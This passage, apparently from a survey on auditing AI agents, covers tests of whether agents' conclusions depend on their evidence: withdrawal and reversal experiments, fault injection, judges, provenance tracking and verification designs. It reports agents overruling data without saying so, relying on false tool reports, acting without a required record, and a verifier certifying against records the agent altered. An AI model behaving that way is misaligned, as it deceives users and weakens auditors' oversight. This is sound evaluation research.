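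Small differences also raise the question of how much influence is enough. Turri suggests that basing may be a matter of degree, with a belief resting more on the reasons that are more central to causing it. He also suggests that a reason may have to make some minimum contribution before a belief rests on it at all.

A changed conclusion does not prove that the agent used the evidence as a reason, either. The shop might instruct the agent to reply "we can't confirm this" whenever a field is empty. The presuming agent would then change its answer when a date is removed, even though it never compared the dates. Deleting a date also shortens the record, which could change the answer if the agent associates long records with late parcels.

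Reversing the record avoids leaving a field empty, and an auditor can make the test more specific by trying several dates. If the agent answers "on time" for deliveries on 1, 2 and 3 May and "late" for 4, 5 and 6 May, and its cutoff moves with the promised date, the pattern is hard to explain unless the agent compares the dates. This is strong evidence about how the agent handles records in general, but weaker evidence about the original answer. An agent like Judy may follow every contrary record and still have started from a presumption in a run where the record agreed with it.

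### When an agent should keep its answer

An agent that keeps its answer after an edit may also be reasoning well. Suppose the shop has four independent records of a delivery, and each is right 90% of the time about whether the parcel was late. Three show that it was late and one shows that it was on time. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the parcel was late are:

$$\frac{9 \times 9 \times 9}{9} = 81 \text{ to } 1$$

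This gives a probability of nearly 99%, so the agent should still answer "late". An auditor who changes only one of four records should not expect the answer to change, because the evidence as a whole still favors "late".

The same reasoning can apply when the agent's other support is a presumption. Suppose 80% of customers who ask about late parcels are right, so the odds of a late delivery are 4 to 1 before the agent reads the record. If the record shows an on-time delivery and such records are right 99% of the time, the probability of a late delivery falls to about 4%, and an agent that still answers "late" is making a mistake. If such records are right only 70% of the time, the probability is still 63%, and "late" remains the better guess. Before treating an unchanged answer as a fault, an auditor therefore needs to know how reliable the edited record would appear to the agent and what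 other evidence it has.

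## What happens when the evidence is withdrawn or reversed?

Zhang and Li proved that a single run can't show whether an answer follows the evidence. To find out whether it does, they gave agents biology questions with data files, edited the files, and ran the agents again. Models' training already covers a lot of biology, so the evidence and the presumption often led to the same answer, as they did for the shop's agent with order 4417.

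### Editing the data

Eighteen of the questions come from BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions based on published studies of individual cells. The files for each question record how active each gene is in each cell. Only 22 of the 193 questions in this part of the benchmark can be answered by computing a single statistic from the files. For four of those, the files don't support the benchmark's answer, so an agent that followed the unedited data would be marked wrong. Zhang and Li used the other 18 and added four problems with synthetic data from GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of statistical reasoning in genomics.

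The experiment fixed the deciding statistic for each BAISBench question in advance and used three new versions of the files. The null version shuffled the cells and genes and renamed labels such as donor codes. The withdrawal removed something the statistic needs, such as the gene in question or all the healthy patients. The reversal made the statistic favour a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes. The statistic was then recomputed on every file to confirm that each edit had worked.

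An edit like this has to reach every copy of the evidence. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, three GPT models that received a long simulator report as a file left it unopened in 42 to 60% of runs. They usually answered from a second file that they had told the simulator to write, which contained the same result with more digits. If an auditor had edited only the report, those agents would have kept their answers, and the auditor might have concluded that they ignored the simulation. Zhang and Li therefore applied each gene edit to every copy of the measurements in the files. They also had to remove clues that the data had been edited, because during development one agent had discovered a swap from a file name stored in the header of a compressed file.

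They ran Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness, and GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra in Codex, three times on each version. They also ran Sonnet 5 once on each version in Biomni, an agent built for biomedical research. No agent had web access.

### The missing gene

On the question mentioned earlier, only five of sixteen runs followed the reversal. The question asks which gene researchers used as a marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The deciding statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. PECAM1 has the highest value, and every run on the original files chose it.

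Zhang and Li then deleted PECAM1 from the files. Opus 5.5's output stated that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still gave PECAM1 as the answer because it was "the only option left". The other fifteen runs also chose PECAM1. Only Haiku's three runs stated that the data could not settle the question.

The reversal swapped the values for PECAM1 and PAX7, so the data now pointed to PAX7. All three Haiku runs and two of the GPT-5.6-Terra runs followed the data and answered PAX7. The benchmark still treated PECAM1 as correct, so it gave these five runs zero and the other eleven full marks.

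### Four routes to a correct answer

Zhang and Li combine the three results into one measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA). Let $a(\cdot)$ be the agent's answer on a version of the data, $E$ the original data, $T_BE$ the withdrawal and $T_CE$ the reversal. Let $c^*$ be the correct answer on the original data and $c'$ the one the reversed data support. Then:

$$\mathrm{EGA} = \Pr\left[a(E) = c^* \;\wedge\; \left(a(T_BE) \neq a(E) \,\vee\, \mathrm{flag}(T_BE)\right) \;\wedge\; a(T_CE) = c'\right]$$

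A run on the original data counts only if its answer is correct, the matching withdrawal run either changes the answer or flags that the data can't decide, and the matching reversal run gives the newly supported answer. A stricter version requires the flag. The two edits also sort correct answers into four main routes:

| Route | After withdrawal | After reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Derived | Changes the answer or flags the gap | Follows the data |
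| Eliminated | Keeps the answer without a flag | Follows the data |
| Reacts to removal only | Changes the answer or flags the gap | Keeps the original answer |
| Recalled | Keeps the answer without a flag | Keeps the original answer |

Only the derived route counts towards EGA. A fifth category covers reversal runs that moved to a third option or gave no answer. On the PECAM1 question, three runs were classed as derived, two as eliminated and eleven as recalled, so accuracy was 100% and EGA was 19% (3/16).

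The label "eliminated" can be harsh, because an agent may rule out the other options by examining the data. If it finds that the other three genes are all inactive in endothelial cells, its choice of the fourth rests on evidence. Withdrawing the direct evidence for the right answer leaves the evidence against the wrong ones, and a multiple-choice format that requires an answer encourages an agent to use it.

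### How often agents followed the data

Null edits changed answers no more often than running the agent again, and 98% of answers agreed in both cases. The changes after withdrawals and reversals are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The table gives the results for the 18 BAISBench questions, in percent.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Credit after withdrawal | Followed the reversal | EGA |
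|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100 | not run | 72 | 67 | 39 |

On average, the three Claude models in Claude Code were 95% accurate with the data and 83% without it, so the data added only 12 percentage points. When the evidence was withdrawn, the models still earned 77% of the available credit. In 35% of these runs they flagged that the data could not determine the answer, but in 84% of those flagged runs they still gave the benchmark's answer. When the evidence was reversed, the models followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

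The agents' average EGA was 41%. About a fifth of the correct answers followed the elimination pattern, and a similar share followed the recall pattern. Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest EGA. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without flagging the gap. Under the stricter measure, every agent's score fell to between 17% and 28%.

These percentages come from few questions. Zhang and Li estimate with 95% confidence that Opus follows reversals between 39 and 80% of the time. Two of the questions allow a second reasonable analysis, but excluding them raises the Claude models' rate of following reversals only from 61 to 65%.

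### Hiding the gene names

An agent might keep its answer after a reversal because it can't analyse the data or because its prior knowledge outweighs the data. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took the ten gene questions mentioned earlier and replaced the gene names with arbitrary identifiers in both the files and the questions. The measurements stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recognise PECAM1.

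| Claude models, ten gene questions | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed the reversal | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

With the names hidden, the agents answered from the original data almost as well as before and followed nearly every reversal. So they could read the reversed data, and prior knowledge is the most likely reason they often didn't follow it when the names were visible. The GPT models changed in the same way. Hiding the names also removes other clues to meaning, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation. Across all 18 questions, runs followed a reversal about as often when the same model had answered correctly without data (62%) as when it had not (57%). If prior knowledge were the only obstacle, the first figure should be clearly lower.

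Hiding names helped less with withdrawals, where the Claude models still earned 52% of the credit, down from 79%. In one run, an agent explained that "G21386 is not in the dataset, so C was chosen by elimination". The agent had no prior knowledge of G21386, but it had checked the other three genes in the data and found that none fitted. Its answer therefore rested partly on the data, even though EGA counts it as ungrounded.

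On the synthetic problems, the agents had little prior knowledge to compete with the data, and their difficulty was the analysis. In one problem, the agent estimates how much the strength of certain DNA loops differs between two groups. Swapping the groups should change the correct answer from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus answered 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 after the swap. Its answer followed the data exactly, but it scored zero both times because its estimate was too far off. Across the four problems, the Claude models' answers changed as they should have 53% of the time, slightly more often than two runs on identical data agreed (47%).

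### Was it wrong to keep the answer?

A person who trusted the textbooks might also have kept some of these answers. The PECAM1 question is about which marker the researchers used in a past study, and editing a file can't change that. Another question was where "the rod opsin gene" is active in the eye, and the gene's name practically gives away the answer, rod cells. When Zhang and Li moved the gene's activity to cone cells, Sonnet measured it correctly but rightly distrusted the altered data. It concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "from known biology".

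Zhang and Li reply that agents apply this suspicion only to measurements that contradict the expected answer. An agent that accepts data only when they agree with the textbook will never discover an error in the textbook. Most runs that kept the original answer also never mentioned a conflict, so the auditor could not have learned that the agent had overruled the data. Reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, should have raised less suspicion, yet agents followed them only slightly more often (67%).

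A low EGA is therefore a problem for a benchmark that is supposed to measure data analysis, whether or not each answer was sensible. The shop's case is simpler because its order record settles whether a parcel was late, and its agent has no comparable knowledge about order 4417.

### Judges, self-reports and repairs

Zhang and Li also tested whether scoring methods reward an agent for following reversed data. They took pairs of reversal runs in which one followed the data and the other didn't, and calculated how often the run that followed the data scored higher, counting ties as half. A good method would come close to 1. The benchmark's own score came to 0.11, which is unsurprising because it compares answers with an answer key that the edit made obsolete. An LLM judge running on Opus 5.5 also read a condensed trace, but it had the old key and was not told about the edit. Its result was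 0.12, and a GPT judge's was 0.10.

Zhang and Li then told the judges that an answer had to be supported by the agent's own analysis, not just match the key. This raised the two judges to 0.83 and 0.73, so the traces contained useful information that the judges had not been using. In one test of withdrawn evidence, Zhang and Li removed all the patients with deep tooth decay from a study of that condition. Agents in all three harnesses reported that these patients were missing, then gave the expected answer from general knowledge. The Opus judge scored each of the three answers 7 out of 10 under the ordinary instructions and 3 under the new ones.

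Each agent also had to state its confidence and whether the data supported its answer. The Claude models' average confidence fell from 90 on the original data to 69 after a withdrawal and 77 after a reversal. After a reversal, they claimed full support in 84% of the runs where their answer followed the data and in only 13% of those where they kept the original answer. These reports help most when the data conflict with what the agent expects. The original files support the right answer, so an agent that recalled it could truthfully report full support, just as the shop's presuming agent could.

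Another repair was to add an answer option stating that the data are insufficient. The Claude models never chose it on the original data, where they remained 97% accurate. They chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs, and their credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. In one case, Sonnet had found that a gene was missing but still answered from what it called "a low-confidence extrapolation". It chose the new option when that was available. Much of the apparent disregard for missing evidence therefore came from an answer format that gave agents no way to report it. The option made little difference for reversals, where agents chose it only 6% of the time, which is appropriate because the reversed data do support an answer.

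### Acting without the record

Agents in SafeActBench, the benchmark of consequential actions described earlier, were free to stop when evidence was missing. *From Evidence to Action* took 43 cases in which the right response is a single action, such as a refund, and made one decisive record unavailable. For 22 of these cases, it also separately changed a field so that the action was no longer allowed. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in its usual harness.

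Withholding the record made agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, and contradicting it made them 55 to 70 points less likely. With the record withheld, agents still acted in 46.5 to 53.5% of the runs they completed.

In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, it called the tool that would normally return that record. A check for such a call would have passed those 65 runs. The count includes any call to that tool at any point in the run, so an agent may have asked for a different record, or asked only after acting. The count therefore doesn't prove that the agents saw the record was missing and acted anyway.

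The researchers then changed what the agents were told about the missing record:

| Runs with an action, out of 43 | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record withheld | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Relevant tool responses supplied to the agent | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Requester claims to have checked the record and found it satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

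The requester's reassurance made agents much less willing to act, and it was the only change with a clear effect on all three. It may have drawn attention to the specific missing record, which the general warning did not do, or it may have made agents suspicious. The experiment can't separate these explanations. How an agent responds to a gap depends heavily on what else is in the prompt, so a withdrawal test in one setting may not predict behaviour in another.

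### Did the agent see the evidence in time?

An agent that repeats something false when its tools could have shown it the truth may have seen the truth and disregarded it, or may never have looked. The difference matters for fault injection tests, where engineers plant an error in a tool's result and see whether the agent relies on it. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that such a test shows reliance *despite* contrary evidence only if the agent received that evidence before it first used the planted information.

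In one of their tests, an airline's booking tool reports that a change succeeded when in fact nothing changed. The agent can discover this by reading the booking again. He and colleagues analysed 141 of these runs across five models, and in 101 of them the agent relied on the false report. Their counts of when the contrary evidence arrived show how much the timing mattered:

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Relied on the false report |
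|---|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Only the 17 runs in the first row can support the claim that an agent disregarded contrary evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs, but it never reread the booking. Its failures therefore show that it doesn't check, but not how it treats a contradiction. GPT-5.6-luna reread the booking in time in all 29 of its runs.

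The models differ in other ways too, so the table alone doesn't prove that seeing the booking made the difference. A test on two of the models gives better evidence. When the researchers changed the stored booking to falsely agree with the tool's report, reliance rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56, so the unchanged booking had evidently kept some agents from making the error.

The same caution applies when evidence is withdrawn or reversed. If the shop reverses the date in order 4417 and the agent still answers "late", the auditor should check the trace to see whether the agent opened the record before answering. If it skipped the lookup, it needs a rule that enforces the lookup, but if it read "2 May" and still answered "late", it needs a different fix. Automatic tools may not be reliable enough to tell these cases apart. He and colleagues found that one of the best tools they tried identified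 the exact step at which an agent first relied on the false information in only 51% of the applicable runs.

### When following the evidence does harm

Agents can also follow evidence too readily. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's instructions and tools the same and varied only whether the tools returned faithful evidence, no evidence, or misleading evidence.

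| Task | Model | Faithful | None | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions that combine several facts | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The first two rows show how closely the words of the answer match the correct one, from 0 to 100, and the others show the percentage correct. In every row, the agent did worse with misleading evidence than with none. By the standard of the previous experiments, these agents depended strongly on their evidence.

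The models are now old, and the question-answering results overstate how often they relied on what they retrieved. The misleading searches returned irrelevant paragraphs, and GPT-4o used 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps on average, so in many runs it probably ran out of steps while still searching for useful evidence. The calculator test shows misplaced reliance more clearly, because the calculator returned plausible numbers that were off by about 10%. Scores also fell much less when only the first search was misleading. Qwen then scored 39.1 on the first task, well above its score with no evidence.

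These results limit what an auditor should conclude from a reversal test. An agent that accepts whatever its tools return would follow every reversal and so pass that part of the test. The test measures quality well only where the agent should trust the edited source over all its other information, as it normally should with the shop's order database.

A model can also be wrong to change its answer after evidence is withdrawn. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told models to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody had priority. In one example, candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the priority is withdrawn. Ten open-weight models, all correct at first, were right only 46.7% of the time after withdrawals that left the correct answer unchanged, compared with 93.1% when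 the answer should have changed. Writing a brief reason before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Reminders to consider the remaining evidence helped little on average across the study's four sets of tasks.

These models gave up answers too easily, whereas Zhang and Li's agents held on to them too firmly. Differences between the settings could explain this. Park and colleagues announced the withdrawal in a message and asked the question again, which may have suggested that the first answer was wrong. Their candidates were also invented, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Zhang and Li's agents had to notice the missing evidence themselves and knew the expected answer. A third experiment, in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), gave results closer to Zhang and Li's. The trained agent responded correctly to 92% of paraphrased evidence but to only 69% of edits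 that changed the meaning, such as deleting the sentence that gave somebody's birthplace.

Park and colleagues' result also exposes a weakness in the basic version of EGA, which counts any change of answer after a withdrawal as a suitable reaction. A model would pass if it abandoned its answer whenever something was missing, but could fail if it correctly kept an answer that the remaining evidence still supported. To prevent that failure, a withdrawal needs to remove every adequate basis for the answer.

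### An agent's tendency and a single run

Even a perfect set of paired runs measures only how an agent tends to behave. It may not show whether a particular earlier answer rested on its evidence, because the paired runs are new and the agent may have done something different in each.

For example, all three of GPT-5.6-Terra's runs on the original data for the PECAM1 question chose PECAM1. After the reversal, two runs followed the data and one didn't. Zhang and Li therefore label two of the original answers "eliminated" and one "recalled", but which answer gets which label depends on how they paired the original runs with the reversal runs. The original runs may not differ in any way that corresponds to the labels. Zhang and Li acknowledge that the routes are patterns of behaviour consistent with recall or elimination, and that they did not observe either process.

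For the same reason, EGA can be lower than the share of answers that rested on the data. Suppose an agent always answers correctly on the original files, but uses the data in a random half of its runs and answers from memory in the rest. It will react to half of the withdrawals and follow half of the reversals, so its EGA will be 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, although half of its original answers rested on the data. If it instead always uses the data on half of the questions and never on the others, its EGA will be 50%. An EGA of 41% would therefore mean that an agent of the first kind used the data in 64% of its runs, and one of the second kind in 41%. Zhang and Li's agents are probably closer to the second kind, since four of the five models they ran three times behaved consistently on the PECAM1 question.

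An auditor can test last Tuesday's answer more directly by restarting that run from its log, as described earlier. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for search agents. It deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned, keeps everything before that point unchanged, and lets the agent continue. The paper attributes any change in what the agent does next to the deleted document alone. That is correct only if a rerun with all ten documents would have matched the original run exactly.

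*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* stopped 131 of GPT-5.2's runs just after a successful simulation, then continued each one three times with the report pasted into the prompt and three times with it supplied as a file. The agent answered 92, 93 and 95 of the 131 questions correctly with the report in the prompt, and 81, 79 and 83 with the file. The difference between the two formats is clear, averaging 9.4 percentage points. But continuations from the same starting point did not always lead to the same result, so a single continuation of one run would have been weak evidence.

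For order 4417, the auditor could run fifty such continuations with the real date and fifty with 2 May. If nearly all of the first group answer "late" and nearly all of the second answer "on time", a record showing 2 May would almost certainly have changed last Tuesday's answer. If only half of the second group answer "on time", the agent is unreliable at this point, and the auditor still cannot tell whether the date mattered in Tuesday's run. Even the clearest result would not rule out an agent like Schönherr's juror Judy, whose belief began as a presumption.

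## Can a system be built so that its trace shows dependence?

Rerunning the shop's agent a hundred times can show how it tends to treat a delivery date, but not always what last Tuesday's answer rested on. Developers can avoid part of this problem by building the link between evidence and conclusion into the harness, the software around the model. Wang and colleagues usually say an auditor has to infer causal dependence, but they make an exception for steps that the harness starts in response to an event. If the shop's harness sends an apology whenever a courier marks an order as delayed, an auditor can tell from the log alone that the mark triggered the apology, because the harness would not have sent it otherwise.

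### A program that draws the conclusion

The shop can let the model find the order and talk to the customer, but leave the conclusion to a program. The harness copies both dates from the database into the program, so the model has no chance to retype them. It then sends the program's result to the customer and logs the record, the program and the result. The program could be as short as this:

```
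def verdict(promised, delivered):
    if delivered is None:
        return "no delivery date"
    if delivered > promised:
        return "late"
    return "on time"
```

Anyone with the log of order 4417 can run the program on 3 May and 6 May and get "late", or change the second date to 2 May and get "on time". The two dates are the program's only inputs, so the customer's wording can't affect the result, and no presumption can produce the answer in place of the dates. An auditor who has read the program therefore needs only one trace to know that the answer depended on the dates. On both the causal and counterfactual accounts, the dates would be the basis of the answer. A doxastic account is harder to apply because a program has no beliefs about which reasons are good, but the engineer who wrote it did have such beliefs, which is probably enough for the shop.

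The guarantee weakens if the model writes the program. A model that assumed the parcel was late could write code that reads both dates and returns "late" whatever they are. The log would still contain a real record and code that anyone can rerun, so the auditor has to read the code or try it on other dates.

Reading the code works for six lines but not for the long scripts that research agents write. In *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007), Cheney, Ahmed and Acar showed how software can trace dependence through database queries. They count part of a result as dependent on part of the input if changing that input may change that part of the result. In their example, a query averages the weights of the proteins in each chemical reaction, and one average is negative because the database contains a weight of −700. The faulty average depends on the weights in it and on the identifiers that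 match proteins to reactions, but not on the proteins' names. Their method never misses a dependence, but it may list inputs that make no difference, and they prove that no algorithm can always find the smallest correct list. The tracking can be as fine as a single number. In an example from *A Core Calculus for Provenance* (2013), changing one of the inputs may alter one entry in a list of three, but the tracking guarantees that the other two stay the same.

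Software can trace dependence this way only if it can track what happens inside the code. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that logs every tool call but can't track what happens inside the commands the agent runs, so it compares the working folder before and after each command. This comparison can show that a script created a results file, but not which data the results depend on.

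*NumTrace* (2026) keeps a more detailed record for financial reports. For every number, it stores the passage the number came from, what the agent took it to measure and, if the agent calculated it, a formula that anyone can rerun on the logged inputs. It builds these records from the finished report, so a matching passage or formula doesn't prove that the agent obtained the number that way. The harness could guarantee that a calculated number came from its formula by running the formula and inserting the result itself.

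### Releasing only answers that pass a check

A program can also check a conclusion that a model has already drawn. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, surrounds models with software written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The model only proposes an action, and the software decides whether it goes ahead. If the shop treated answers in the same way, the rule would be:

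$$y = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \mathrm{Check}(E, p, a) \text{ succeeds} \\ \text{no answer} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $p$ its derivation of that answer from the record $E$, and $y$ what the customer receives. Suppose the model answers that the parcel is late without relying on the record. With the real record, it can still write a valid derivation of "late", and the harness releases the answer. If the record instead showed delivery on 2 May, no valid derivation would exist, and the harness would release nothing.

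The answer the customer receives therefore depends on the record, even though the model's proposal did not. The trace proves that the shop would not have sent "late" if the record had shown an on-time delivery, but not that the model used the dates to decide. With this model, the system would never answer "on time".

Koomullil aims only to verify that an output meets a stated condition, given the system's inputs, and does not try to prove that the output is true of the world. In a test with a small file system, the Lean software blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions and no harmless ones, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The remaining unsafe actions got through the Lean software because the developers' conditions did not cover them.

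### Following links between claims

Agents often build one conclusion on another. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, keep a map of what each claim in a conversation rests on and whether it still stands. A language model reads each message and converts it into operations such as "observe", "support" or "revise". An ordinary program then applies these operations to the map. To check a new claim $c$, the program follows the links backwards:

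$$c \text{ is grounded} \iff \mathrm{Dep}^*(c) \subseteq S$$

$\mathrm{Dep}^*(c)$ contains $c$ and everything it rests on, directly or through other claims. $S$ is the set of claims that are still accepted. For order 4417, the map might link a refund to the conclusion "late", and "late" to the delivery date. If the courier later corrects the date, the program can trace the links from the date to the conclusion and the refund, and flag both.

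He and colleagues prove that the program finds all the recorded dependents of a withdrawn claim and no others. Following only direct links found the complete set in 13 of 64 test scenarios, while following whole chains found it in all 64. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given the relevant chain, so the program was no more accurate on these tests. Its advantages are its guarantee and low cost.

But the links come from what the agent wrote. If the presuming agent writes "it was late, because it arrived on 6 May", the map will contain the same link as it does for the agent that compared the dates. The map can also mishandle a belief like So-Hyun's, which rests on two reasons that would each be enough. If the model records both reasons as supports for a single argument, withdrawing either makes the claim ungrounded. The claim stays grounded only if the model has recorded a separate argument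 for each reason.

### Certificates for finished work

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that cover an agent's whole task. One language-model role turns a finished run into a graph of claims, and another lists the checks each claim must pass. When listing checks for the final result, the second role sees only the task and information about the starting files, so the agent can't lower the standard by redescribing its goal. A third role looks for gaps in the list, and three more propose a method for each check, carry it out and review the outcome. An ordinary program then calculates the verdict, never counting a crashed check in the agent's favour, and stores it with the evidence as a certificate.

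Sun and colleagues tested this on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with five runs for each of 89 tasks. The verifier had to pick a successful run for each task. In 53 tasks the five runs all succeeded or all failed, so the choice mattered only in the other 36. Ranking the runs by certificate put a successful run first in 30 of those 36, compared with 24 for a verifier that used the same model to score the text of the runs. This comparison may favour the certificates, because a task counted as a success if any of the runs tied for first had succeeded. Ties are more likely with certificates, which sort runs into only a few grades.

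One certificate exposed a faulty run that the benchmark had given full marks. The agent had written fast code for a matrix problem. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the code gave a wrong answer. The certificate stores that input, so anyone can reproduce the failure. Agents that received the verifier's objections while working solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without the objections. But they took about ten times as long, and the extra work may explain part of the gain.

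A program calculates the verdict from the checks, so the certificate shows what the verdict rests on, but not what the agent's conclusion rested on. Broken steps in the agent's argument don't affect the verdict on the final result, so an agent that guessed correctly could still receive a full certificate.

Sometimes the verdict itself depends on records the agent wrote or changed. In one task, the agent had to deliver the document ranked fifth by similarity to a query. It got the ranking wrong, but the verifier certified the result because the document matched the agent's own logged ranking. When a stronger model took over the verifier's roles, it certified only what the log and the file contained, and the verdict fell to "partial". On another task, both models accepted work that they had checked against a database the agent had repaired.

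### An answering step that sees only the evidence

The shop can also leave the conclusion to a model but control what that model sees. One model collects the records. The harness then opens a new conversation with a second model and gives it only the order record and a neutral question, such as whether the parcel came before or after the promised date. The second model never sees the customer's complaint, so the complaint can't influence it directly. The log of its prompt proves this, provided the harness passes on the records themselves and not a summary by the first model, which might already contain the words "confirmed late".

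The second model still has its prior knowledge. That hardly matters for order 4417, but it does for well-known genes, where hiding the names made agents follow the data far more often. Hiding the names also makes a correct answer stronger evidence that the model used the data, for the reasons given in the earlier calculation, although the answer might still be a guess. But a model that can't recognise a gene also can't notice that a measurement of it is implausible.

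*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that uses this kind of isolation to grade agents' work. An investigating model searches the files and the trace, and submits claims, each with the location of its source. Software checks exact values. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model judges it from only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't sway it. SAURON accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it, and keeps those claims as a receipt. In 637 pairs of runs, each with one faulty and one clean version, it caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Because the separate model sees the claim it is judging, this check tests whether the passage supports the claim, not whether the model would have reached the same conclusion from the passage alone.

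Developers can also test how much of the evidence a model needs. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) compares a model's answer from a full text with its answer from part of it. If the answers match, the part was enough. But they would also match if the model answered from memory, so the developer also needs to run the model without the relevant passage.

### Unguessable values

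If the agent returns a random code planted in the record, the record almost certainly reached the model, but the agent may have copied the code without using the dates. A better test makes the answer hard to guess. For example, the harness could create a test copy of order 4417, set the delivery date at random between 1 and 1,000 days after the promised date, and prompt the agent for the number of days the parcel was late. That number isn't in the record, so the agent can't copy it, and a guess would be right one time in 1,000. Guesses about two independently chosen dates would both be right one time in a million, so an agent that answers both correctly has almost certainly calculated the difference between the dates.

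This proof covers only the test copies. The real parcel's delay of three days is easy to guess, and an agent that sees a delay of 700 days may suspect a test and be more careful than usual.

### Storing a second run

The harness can also produce its own paired run for every answer by replaying the agent from just after the lookup, with 2 May in place of 6 May, and storing both runs in the same log.

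According to *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), which concerns biomedical research agents, restoring the input at a decision point reproduces the outcome if the agent is deterministic and the later conditions are the same. If the agent's choices are partly random, it reproduces the probability of each outcome. To replace a tool result that the agent has already used, the harness must also discard any messages, tool records and pending actions that depended on the result, along with anything the server has cached from them. Otherwise, the agent might read its own earlier note, "three days late", and repeat it regardless of the new date.

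Models can be fairly consistent when rerun with nothing changed. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which models with fixed settings reproduced more than 98% of their tokens. The remaining tokens can still matter, since a single one can change "late" to "on time". *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* reports a test that generated 50 answers to each question. The exact wording varied about 1 to 7% of the time, but the meaning was the same more than 99% of the time. Agents run for longer, so differences have more chances to build up.

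The second run should immediately follow the first. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that later reruns often fail because a tool does not allow them or because nobody kept the original data. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) proposes building the record of dependencies into the system that runs the steps, so that the system can determine what to replay after a change.

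The shop could hold back the first answer until the second arrives. If the agent also answers "late" for 2 May, the harness would send the case to a person. Every answer that reaches a customer would then come with evidence that the agent followed a contrary record at the same point. An agent like Judy would pass this check, but the shop has little reason to mind.

### Who chooses the evidence?

All these designs can give a misleading result if the agent chooses which evidence to use. Suppose order 4417 has two delivery scans, one at a neighbour's house on 2 May and one at the customer's door on 6 May. A presuming agent could pass only the second to the date program, which would correctly return "late". Rerunning the program would confirm the calculation but wouldn't check the agent's choice of scan.

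This is a greater danger in research. Suppose an agent tests whether a new courier is slower in each of ten regions, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The agent could report only a region with a false alarm, using genuine data and code that anyone can rerun. A complete log would also contain the other nine tests, but an auditor who checked only the reported test would miss them.

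The shop can fix the choice in advance by having the harness request every delivery scan. It then needs to know that it received them all. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* uses the idea of a *certain answer* from database theory. If $R$ is the set of rows that a query returned, the possible states of the database are:

$$\mathrm{Rep} = \{S : R \subseteq S,\ S \text{ satisfies every reported fact}\}$$

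An answer is certain if it holds in all of these states. If the query returns only the scan from 6 May, some of the possible states also contain an earlier scan, so "late" is not certain. If the database also reports that it returned every scan for the order, the answer becomes certain, assuming the rows are accurate. Only the database can supply that report, because no model, however capable, can work out from the rows alone whether any are missing.

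Automatic selection can also leave out facts needed to reach an answer. In one test of *Grounded Continuation*, models answered questions that required combining several facts, using only records still counted as valid. They were 64 to 74% accurate, compared with 4 to 13% for ordinary retrieval. But for 64 of the 400 questions, those records contained no chain of facts leading to the expected answer.

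### Translating text into a form a program can check

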